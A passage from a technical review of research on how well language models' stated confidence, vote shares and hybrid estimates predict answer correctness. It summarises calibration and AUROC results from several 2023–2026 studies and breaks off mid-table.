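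The trained model seemed to write only percentages from its training examples. When the researchers replaced percentages with five labels, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest". A model can evidently learn to attach almost any label to a level of reliability.

### Asking chat models directly

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) skipped the extra training and asked chat models to state a probability. It used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and all 817 from TruthfulQA. It concluded that the confidence stated by models trained with human feedback is often better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers.

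Many of the models did not reveal token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten short answers and used the share of the most common one. Their baseline is therefore a vote share without reasoning chains. The table compares its ECE with that of stated confidence. The prompts for stated confidence asked for either one guess or four, with a probability for each guess.

| Model and questions | Share of ten samples | One guess | Four guesses |
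|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2, TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2, SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2, TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |

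Asking for one guess lowered the ECE in eight of the nine rows, but usually only modestly. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking for several guesses may also help because, if only one can be right and the model gives its second choice 20%, it can give its first choice at most 80% without contradicting itself.

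The results varied with the model and the prompt. With the older Claude 1, asking for one guess raised the ECE on SciQ from 0.216 to 0.265. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, asking for the probability in a follow-up message instead of together with the answer raised the ECE for a single guess from 0.068 to 0.131. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help.

Tian and colleagues also let the models choose phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. The phrases did about as well as numbers. Replacing the survey values with the model's measured accuracy for each phrase cut GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.241 to 0.082, though measuring that accuracy requires questions with known answers.

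The study does not show that stated confidence beats actual token probabilities. In Kumaran's later test of four post-trained models, described above, the option probabilities ranked answers better than the stated ratings did.

### Five prompt designs

Xiong and colleagues compared five ways of asking.

- The plain prompt requests an answer and a confidence level.
- The step-by-step prompt tells the model to reason before giving both.
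- The fresh-session design obtains the answer in one conversation, then shows the question and answer in a separate conversation and asks how likely the answer is to be right.
- The confidence-per-step prompt asks the model to rate each step of its reasoning. The product of the ratings is the final estimate.
- The several-guesses prompt is the one from Tian and colleagues.

Using a fresh session is based on the idea that people find others' mistakes more easily than their own. Multiplying the ratings of separate steps makes the estimate depend on how finely the model divides its work. Five steps at 95% give 0.77, but twenty give 0.36. The product also assumes that errors in different steps are independent and that any single error makes the answer wrong.

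With the plain prompt, the five models gave these results. The averages cover eight datasets, including arithmetic, law, business ethics and questions about dates.

| Model | ECE, average | AUROC, average | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 | 0.827 | 0.512 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 | 0.760 | 0.521 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 | 0.718 | 0.588 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 | 0.660 | 0.650 |
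| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 | 0.310 | 0.810 |

Most of the stated confidence values were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, but accuracy was far lower. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate how people talk about confidence. The clustering also makes it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones, because both often receive the same number.

Better prompts mostly improved calibration without improving how well confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of GSM8K questions correctly and gave every answer 100% confidence. Its ECE was only 0.064, the difference between 100% and 93.6%, but the confidence levels contained no information about which answers were wrong.

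No design was best in every case. On GPT-3.5, the several-guesses prompt did best over five datasets, with an ECE of 0.178, compared with 0.250 for the step-by-step prompt, and an AUROC of 0.652, compared with 0.564. The fresh session gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4. On arithmetic, counting votes among five sampled chains ranked GPT-3.5's answers much better than any stated confidence did. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.927 with vote counting and 0.548 with the step-by-step prompt.

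### Why the two 2023 studies seem to disagree

Tian and colleagues recommend asking the model for its confidence, while Xiong and colleagues doubt that the answers are reliable. Their measurements for GPT-4 are nevertheless similar. Its ECE averages 0.192 over Tian's three datasets with a single guess, and 0.180 over Xiong's eight with the plain prompt. The match is partly luck, because the questions and the details of the calculation differ, but the two groups clearly did not observe opposite behaviour.

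The two papers judged stated confidence against different standards. Tian and colleagues asked whether it beats the vote share of ten short answers, which is badly overconfident in these models. Xiong and colleagues asked whether it is good enough to rely on, and they compared it with votes from full reasoning chains, a much stronger baseline.

The tasks also differ. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall and left open whether their findings would extend to reasoning. Xiong and colleagues included arithmetic, where the plain prompt led to many wrong answers with high stated confidence. They also included GPT-3 and Vicuna, which had the highest errors of the five models.

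The two papers also measure ranking differently. Tian and colleagues report an "AUC" of 0.937 for GPT-4 on TriviaQA, which is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. If every answer had the same confidence, this area would equal the model's accuracy. An accurate model can therefore score highly even if its confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the figure cannot be compared with Xiong's AUROC of 0.627.

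### Stated confidence in reasoning models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same underlying models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model had to solve each problem, reason about its confidence and choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Across six datasets, the reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

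In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning chains, from those of reinforcement learning, which then rewards the model for reaching correct answers. On mathematics, science and logic problems, distillation improved calibration and reinforcement learning generally improved it further. But on factual questions, small distilled models often became worse calibrated.

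Both studies tested the same two models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. Each cell lists the ordinary model first and the distilled reasoning model second.

| Questions | Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon | 0.718, 0.727 | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| NonambigQA (factual) | Yoon | 0.517, 0.491 | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.720, 0.749 |
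| AIME (competition maths) | Zeng | 0.097, 0.657 | 0.752, 0.240 | 0.695, 0.813 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Zeng | 0.394, 0.626 | 0.411, 0.217 | 0.603, 0.798 |
| FreshQA (factual) | Zeng | 0.352, 0.363 | 0.438, 0.483 | 0.732, 0.769 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual) | Zeng | 0.053, 0.073 | 0.623, 0.702 | 0.615, 0.611 |

ECE can fall because confidence falls or because accuracy rises. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On AIME, that gives an average confidence of about 0.85 for the ordinary model and 0.90 for the reasoning model. The reasoning model's ECE was therefore lower because its accuracy was higher, not because it was less confident. But its AUROC was also higher, so its confidence was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

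On TriviaQA, accuracy hardly changed and the same sum fell from about 0.85 to 0.77, so the reasoning model did state lower confidence there. On SimpleQA, the sum rose from about 0.68 to 0.78, while accuracy rose by only two points.

The two ECEs on SimpleQA cover different questions, because Zeng and colleagues scored only the questions that each model attempted. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined to answer 2,492 times and the distilled reasoning model only 76 times, so the reasoning model's ECE covers many questions that the ordinary model declined. Declining less often is also a problem in itself, since "I don't know" is a way of expressing uncertainty.

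Not every reasoning model showed the decline on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger one, had an ECE of 0.324 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.515 for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.

A reasoning model can be better calibrated than a non-reasoning model and still be poorly calibrated. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level questions, the distilled Qwen reasoning model in Yoon's study had a Brier score of 0.305, compared with 0.416 for the non-reasoning model. Lower is better, and stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The reasoning model's AUROC was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

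### Whether longer reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to behaviors in the models' reasoning, such as trying alternatives and backtracking. They interrupted the reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. In one example, the distilled Qwen model gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence fell when it considered Pericles instead and recovered after it rejected him.

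Across many questions, reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as their chains of thought progressed, while non-reasoning models showed no significant trend. Removing the alternatives and revisions from the chains made calibration significantly worse. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when the prompt contained examples of this exploratory style. Telling a model to reason explicitly about its confidence had only a limited benefit.

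In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five datasets. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. For every model, the expected calibration error (ECE) tended to be higher on datasets where accuracy was lower, although Claude stayed fairly well calibrated even there. The correlation between ECE and accuracy was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, but each figure is based on only five datasets. A model that always stated the same high confidence would have a correlation of −1, because its ECE would be that confidence minus its accuracy.

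Mei and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Averaged over the datasets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although their summary is that it makes models more overconfident. The effect on calibration depended on whether the extra reasoning produced more right answers. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and the ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose by much more, as the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

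These results are compatible with Yoon's. Trying out alternatives helps when the model knows enough to recognise a better one. SimpleQA mostly asks for obscure facts, and a model that never learned a fact cannot recover it by thinking for longer, though it can produce more arguments for a guess. None of the three studies tests this explanation directly, but it fits the table, where the reasoning model is better calibrated on TriviaQA and worse on SimpleQA. The prompts may also matter, since Yoon's included a separate step for reasoning about confidence.

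Mei and colleagues gave a model its own reasoning in a new session and asked it to find flaws before stating its confidence again. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. In one case, a model was 75% confident that a commission by the artist Jasper Johns dated from 1961, when the right year was 1969. After reviewing its reasoning, it lowered its confidence to 20%.

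The ECEs above are a poor guide to the exact calibration error of current frontier models, because the newest proprietary models in the three studies date from early 2025. Barkan and colleagues tested newer models, but with reasoning switched off, and the developers' reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contain no calibration figures.

### Elaborate prompts on reasoning models

More elaborate prompts might help more when the model reasons in long chains. Del and colleagues tested this on three reasoning models with publicly available weights: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Three of their six methods asked for confidence along with the answer. The other three used a second pass as a judge, which read the whole chain and gave a score. The table shows the average AUROC.

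| Method | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Request to check the reasoning first | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Request to reflect on certainty while reasoning | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Judge, plain instructions | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Judge, checks the reasoning steps | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Judge, looks for hedging words | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

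No alternative beat the plain request by more than 0.018. The largest gain, in the humanities, required a second pass through the model. In science the plain request did best. The mathematics column is noisy because one of its three datasets has only 60 problems. Looking for hedging words did worst in every column, even though reasoning models use such words often. The small gains are consistent with Mei and colleagues' finding that changing the prompt affected reasoning models much less than earlier ones.

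The subject of the questions mattered more than the prompt. In Del's main experiment, which asked the model to reflect on its certainty, the AUROC of a single stated confidence was 0.792 on business questions and 0.574 on law questions.

### Whether the signal exists before the reasoning

Podolak and Verma argue that when reasoning improves a model's stated confidence, it does so by creating new information rather than by helping the model report information it already had. They gave 270 questions about facts and mathematics to the same distilled Qwen model that Yoon and Zeng used. They controlled the length of the reasoning chain by cutting it off at a chosen number of tokens or by adding "Wait," to make the model continue.

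Allowing the model 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 63% and the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80. Confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%. On factual questions, longer reasoning did not improve accuracy, but it did improve how well stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

They also compared stated confidence with semantic entropy over ten answers sampled without reasoning, which used about 220 tokens per question in total.

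| Questions | Stated, no reasoning | Stated, about 220 tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Factual | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy still ranked answers better on the same budget, though the gap on factual questions was small. However, each AUROC is calculated from the method's own answers, which differ between methods. On mathematics, the reasoning model got 56% right, while the sampled short answers were right only 25% of the time.

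Podolak and Verma then gave the chains to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to estimate how likely the model that wrote them was to settle on each answer mentioned. With chains of about 3,400 tokens, the spread of these estimates predicted errors almost as well as the model's own confidence (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851). They conclude that stated confidence summarises the alternatives in the text, and that the model has no hidden measure of its uncertainty to draw on.

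The experiment supports only the weaker claim that a long chain contains enough information to predict errors. It doesn't show that the model lacked this information beforehand. The two scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. Even without reasoning, stated confidence on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.66, which is weak but better than chance.

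Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found more direct evidence of a signal that precedes the request. They studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, with no reasoning chain, and looked at its internal activity at the line break just after the answer, before the point where it must state its confidence. When they replaced this activity with activity from a question on which the model had been unsure, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it.

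The stored signal also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so it seems to involve some assessment of the answer beyond its fluency. That assessment is far from perfect, since Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, not much above the 0.66 in Podolak and Verma's test without reasoning. A model can judge its answer early and still improve that judgment by reasoning.

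### Separate internal signals for accuracy and confidence

A model's internal state might also contain good information about its accuracy that isn't reflected in the confidence score it writes. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model's internal state at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states.

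One probe was trained to predict how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model states when asked only for a rating. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions, so the model's state contains useful information about both.

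The two directions were almost at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likely accuracy but does not use that information when stating its confidence.

The geometry alone does not prove this. Two random directions in a space with a few thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so unrelated directions would give a value near zero. But two probes with orthogonal weights can still produce correlated predictions if the numbers they take as input tend to rise and fall together. The probes also came from different prompts, one asking for an answer and the other for a rating.

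Miao and Ungar also computed directions for confidence and accuracy from differences between average states, such as those with high and low stated confidence. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and recommend asking for confidence separately. They tested only one small base model, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens in models trained to reason at length. With GPT-3.5, however, Tian got a lower ECE by asking for a single guess and its probability together than by asking for them separately.

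Shifting the models' internal state along the confidence direction changed the confidence they stated. On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 45%. Shifting its internal state one way lowered this to 18%, and shifting it the other way raised it to 86%. Miao and Ungar used this to build a correction that moves the stated confidence towards the accuracy probe's estimate. They report that it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a compact internal circuit and reports that intervening on it substantially improved calibration. Both corrections require access to the model's internals.

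## Combining agreement with stated confidence

Vote share compares answers across several chains, while stated confidence comes from within one, so each can reveal uncertainty that the other misses. For example, three different answers with 95% stated confidence in each show uncertainty only in the vote share, while the same answer given eight times with 60% stated confidence shows it only in the stated confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for hybrid estimates, noting that agreement reflects how stable the output is, stated confidence reflects the model's assessment of itself, and neither is reliable in every setting.

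Combining agreement with stated confidence helps only if their errors partly differ. There was some reason to doubt this for reasoning models, because within one long chain a model may already try and reject the alternatives that would otherwise appear in separate samples. A second chain could then add little to the confidence stated at the end of the first.

### Two formulas

Xiong and colleagues use stated confidence to weight the votes. If chain i gives answer aᵢ with stated confidence cᵢ, then

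confidence in answer a = Σ cᵢ × 1(aᵢ = a) / Σ cᵢ

If two sampled answers are Paris, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, and a third is Lyon, with 50%, the confidence-weighted share for Paris is 1.7/2.2, or 0.77. Its plain vote share would be 0.67.

Del and colleagues add the two signals with equal weight:

hybrid = ½ × vote share + ½ × average stated confidence

The average covers only the samples that gave the winning answer, and a random draw settles ties. The table shows both formulas applied to two samples.

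| Two samples | Vote share | Average stated confidence | Equal-weight sum | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, at 90% and 80% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 1 |
| Same answer, at 60% and 50% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 1 |
| Different answers, at 90% each | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

When all the samples agree, the weighted vote equals 1 whatever their stated confidence, because its numerator and denominator are the same. Vote share is also 1 on these questions, so neither measure can rank them. The equal-weight sum can, because it still varies with stated confidence.

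### Early results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xiong and colleagues tested the weighted vote on GPT-4, with five samples per question and a prompt that asked for several guesses. They also tried a method called Pair-Rank, which ignores the stated percentages and uses only the order of the guesses. It looks for the set of answer probabilities that best explains the observed orders, assuming that

P(A ranks above B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

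If only two answers appear, and A ranks above B in four of five replies, the best fit gives A a probability of 0.8.

| AUROC on | Vote share | Weighted vote | Pair-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.844 | 0.410 | 0.803 |
| Law | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| Dates | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| Sport | 0.603 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| StrategyQA | 0.654 | 0.705 | 0.621 |
| Business ethics | 0.563 | 0.844 | 0.676 |
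| Average | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

The weighted vote ranked answers best on five of the six datasets but did worse than guessing on GSM8K, so on average it tied with plain voting. Pair-Rank was the best calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.069 against 0.120 for plain voting. The paper lists an average ECE of 0.148 for the weighted vote, but the six dataset entries average 0.115, so the weighted vote may have been slightly better calibrated than plain voting rather than worse.

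*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) proposed BSDetector, which scores an answer that the model has already given at temperature 0. The score is a sum, as in the later method from Del's group, but its components are different.

1. Sample five more answers at temperature 1, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.
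2. Compare each one with the original. A small language model estimates the probability that the two contradict each other, and an exact match earns some extra credit. The average similarity is the consistency score.
3. Ask the model twice whether its original answer is correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0.
4. Compute 0.7 × consistency + 0.3 × self-assessment.

If four of the five samples match the original answer and one fully contradicts it, consistency is 0.8. If the model then answers "correct" once and "not sure" once, self-assessment is 0.75, and the final score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785. Chen and Mueller gave the model three options instead of a scale from 0 to 100 because ratings on that scale were nearly always above 90.

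The table shows the AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last two columns differ only in whether the sampling prompt asked for reasoning.

| Dataset | Sampling alone | Self-assessment alone | Hybrid, no reasoning prompt | Full hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
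| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

The full hybrid scored much higher than the other methods in every comparison, but the "sampling alone" baseline had no reasoning prompt. On GSM8K, the hybrid without the reasoning prompt scored only 0.006 higher than self-assessment alone, so almost all of the improvement there came from reasoning. On TriviaQA, most of the improvement came from combining the signals.

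Chen and Mueller also used the score to choose among five candidate answers, which took about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 69.4% on GSM8K, but only from 72.7% to 73.2% on CSQA. The reasoning prompt probably also contributed much of the arithmetic gain, since the method checked candidates written without that prompt against samples written with it.

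### Two samples against eight

None of these experiments involved reasoning models. Del and colleagues tested the same three open reasoning models as in their comparison of prompts, on 17 tasks, most of them subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. They generated ten samples per question and repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of them to estimate the AUROC for each number of samples. The table shows averages over models and tasks.

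| Estimate | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Vote share | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Vote share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Hybrid | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

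("Science" here includes engineering, health and economics, and "humanities" includes law, business and psychology.)

In all three areas, the hybrid with two samples ranked answers better than either signal alone did with eight. The paper reports a gain over a single stated confidence of 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in the other two areas, but part of that comes from averaging two stated confidences instead of using one. Comparing the hybrid with stated confidence from the same two samples better measures what agreement adds. By that comparison, the hybrid gains 0.108 in mathematics, 0.044 in science and 0.045 in the humanities.

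Del and colleagues also measured how similarly the two signals rank questions, using Kendall's τ, which compares how many pairs of questions the signals put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was low with two samples and rose with more. It was lower in mathematics than elsewhere. The hybrid gained most where the correlation was lowest. They conclude that the signals carry different information at first and converge with more sampling.

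Some of that convergence may only reflect less noise in the vote share. A vote share from two samples is a very rough measurement, so it correlates weakly even with a signal that tracks the same uncertainty.

### How well the averages hold up

AIME, one of the three mathematics tasks, has only 60 competition problems but makes up a third of the mathematics average. With eight samples, gpt-oss-20b got about 98% of them right, leaving roughly one error. When only one answer is wrong, the AUROC is the fraction of right answers that rank above it, so the result depends on where that one problem ranks. For this model's stated confidence from one sample, the AUROC was 0.576 with a standard deviation of 0.211.

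The true uncertainty is larger still. The standard deviations reflect redrawing the samples but not the questions, and with only 60 questions, the choice of questions affects the results a great deal. The standard deviations also shrink automatically at larger budgets, because any two draws of eight from the same ten samples share at least six.

Leaving out AIME reduces the two-sample hybrid's gain over a single stated confidence in mathematics from 0.129 to 0.079, not far above the 0.064 found outside mathematics. On the two remaining tasks, a single stated confidence averages 0.737 and the two-sample hybrid 0.816. Stated confidence from eight samples averages 0.812, nearly matching the two-sample hybrid. Mathematics still benefits more from additional samples, with the hybrid reaching about 0.856 at eight.

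The baseline for mathematics may also be a little weak. The main experiment used the prompt that asked models to reflect on their certainty, but a plain request scored 0.038 higher in mathematics in the earlier comparison of prompts.

Del and colleagues write that vote share does not overtake stated confidence within the range they tested. That holds for the averages but not for every task. With eight samples, vote share was ahead on four of the 17:

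| Task | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Vote share, 8 samples | Hybrid, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.817 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Law | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 |
| Physics | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.823 |
| Engineering | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.865 |

The differences in physics and engineering are small, and the AIME figures are unreliable for the reasons above. Law is the clearest exception. It has 1,101 questions, and vote share led in all three models. Stated confidence on the law questions was barely better than guessing, regardless of the number of samples.

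The two-sample hybrid beat both eight-sample signals on 14 of the 17 tasks and fell slightly short on AIME, law and GPQA. With eight samples, the hybrid was best on all 17. The results therefore support combining the signals more strongly than they support stopping at two samples.

### Breaking ties

With two samples, vote share can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves many ties. AUROC counts each tie as half, so any signal that orders tied answers better than chance will raise AUROC.

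Suppose the two samples agree on 95% of the questions that the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. If we pair a random right answer with a random wrong one, the right one has the higher vote share in 38% of pairs (0.95 × 0.4), and the two tie in 59%. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.38 + 0.295, or 0.675, close to the 0.666 that Del and colleagues found in science. If stated confidence then orders 70% of the tied pairs correctly, the AUROC rises to 0.38 + 0.7 × 0.59, or 0.793. The actual hybrid scored 0.802, so tie-breaking alone could explain nearly all of its lead over the two-sample vote share.

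It would also explain why the weights hardly matter. Del and colleagues varied the weight on vote share, λ, from 0 to 1, and AUROC barely changed except near the two ends. With two samples, agreement adds λ/2 to the score, while a 30-point difference in stated confidence adds 0.3 × (1 − λ). If all stated confidences lie between 70% and 100%, then for any λ from about 0.38 to just below 1, every answer with agreement outranks every answer without it. Stated confidence only determines the order within each group, so the ranking is the same for all these weights.

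This account suggests that much of the hybrid's advantage over voting arises because a vote over a few samples can produce only a few distinct scores, which leaves many answers tied. Stated confidence is still useful if it breaks those ties correctly, but any other informative score might do so equally well.

### Using confidence to choose the answer

The same question about ties comes up when stated confidence helps to pick the answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give each chain a weight that depends on its confidence score:

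weight of chain i = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σ exp(cⱼ/T)

The answer with the largest total weight wins. T is a constant tuned on questions with known answers. A large T makes the weights nearly equal, as in plain voting, while with a very small T the most confident chain's answer wins. If two chains give answer A at 0.6 and one gives B at 0.9, A wins only if T is above about 0.43.

The tests covered nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, all from before reasoning models became common, on four reasoning benchmarks. The table shows how many fewer samples weighted voting needed to match the accuracy of plain voting.

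| Source of the weights | Saving with 5 samples | Saving with 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 41% | 46% |
| P(True), only to break ties | 27% | 28% |
| Probability of the text | 22% | 31% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 22% | 30% |
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 18% | 10% |

When answers were weighted by P(True), ten samples did as well on average as 18.6 samples with plain voting. Using P(True) only to break ties kept well over half of this reduction in samples. Taking the answer from the single most confident chain did worse than plain voting.

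The accuracy of voting rises slowly after the first few chains, so a small gain in accuracy corresponds to a large saving in samples. At ten samples, weighting by P(True) improved accuracy by 1.1% in relative terms, and weighting by stated confidence improved it by 0.4%. Effects this small are hard to detect in one dataset with one model, which may be why Althoubi found no benefit from weighting in any of 280 separate comparisons, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled about 150,000 results. Without tuning T, the saving in samples from P(True) weighting at ten samples fell from 46% to about 30%.

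The 0-or-1 rating had the best calibration, with an ECE of only 0.005 after rescaling, but it was the least useful for voting, saving the fewest samples at ten. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that is right on 95% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones, and whose confidence is always 0.95 on the easy ones and 0.05 on the hard ones. These scores are perfectly calibrated and have a high AUROC, but they cannot help choose between two answers to the same question.

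They therefore measured how often the right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question. The figure was 62.3% for P(True), 56.1% for confidence on the 0-to-100 scale and 52.2% for the 0-or-1 rating. Guessing would give 50%. Del's experiments compare answers to different questions, so good results there don't guarantee that stated confidence will pick the right answer when two reasoning chains disagree.

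### Discounting confidence that fits rival answers too

AUROC also doesn't measure whether a hybrid score is accurate as a probability. When two samples give different answers, at most one is right, so an answer picked at random from the two is right at most half the time. Yet the equal-weight sum is 0.70 when both samples state 90% confidence. For such pairs, the sum is too high on average whenever the average stated confidence is above 50%. Anyone who wants to use the sum as a probability first has to recalibrate it on questions with known answers.

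Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, tackle the overconfidence directly. They suspect that a model which knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. It might give 60% to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method, DINCO, has the model generate alternative answers, asks about each one separately, and divides:

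normalised confidence = confidence in the answer / total confidence in the answer and its alternatives

Dividing the confidence of 0.6 by the total of 1.2 gives 0.5. If the total is below 1, the confidence stays as it was. A small language model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or do not contradict the main answer. The final estimate is the plain average of normalised confidence and vote share. If three of five samples agreed on 1980, the vote share would be 0.6 and the final estimate would be (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55.

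Asking about each alternative separately is essential, because a model shown all of them together can use arithmetic to make its confidence numbers add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency. In a test with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, total confidence was higher on average for questions the model got wrong, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin had predicted.

The table compares DINCO, which uses five samples and five alternatives, with a vote share from ten samples. The trivia results use P(True) as the model's confidence. For the two larger models, the table gives results both with P(True) and with confidence written as text.

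| Model and questions | ECE, vote share | ECE, normalised | ECE, DINCO | AUROC, vote share | AUROC, normalised | AUROC, DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.785 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.808 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.713 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
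| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA, P(True) | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA, text | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.161 | 0.750 | 0.607 | 0.605 |
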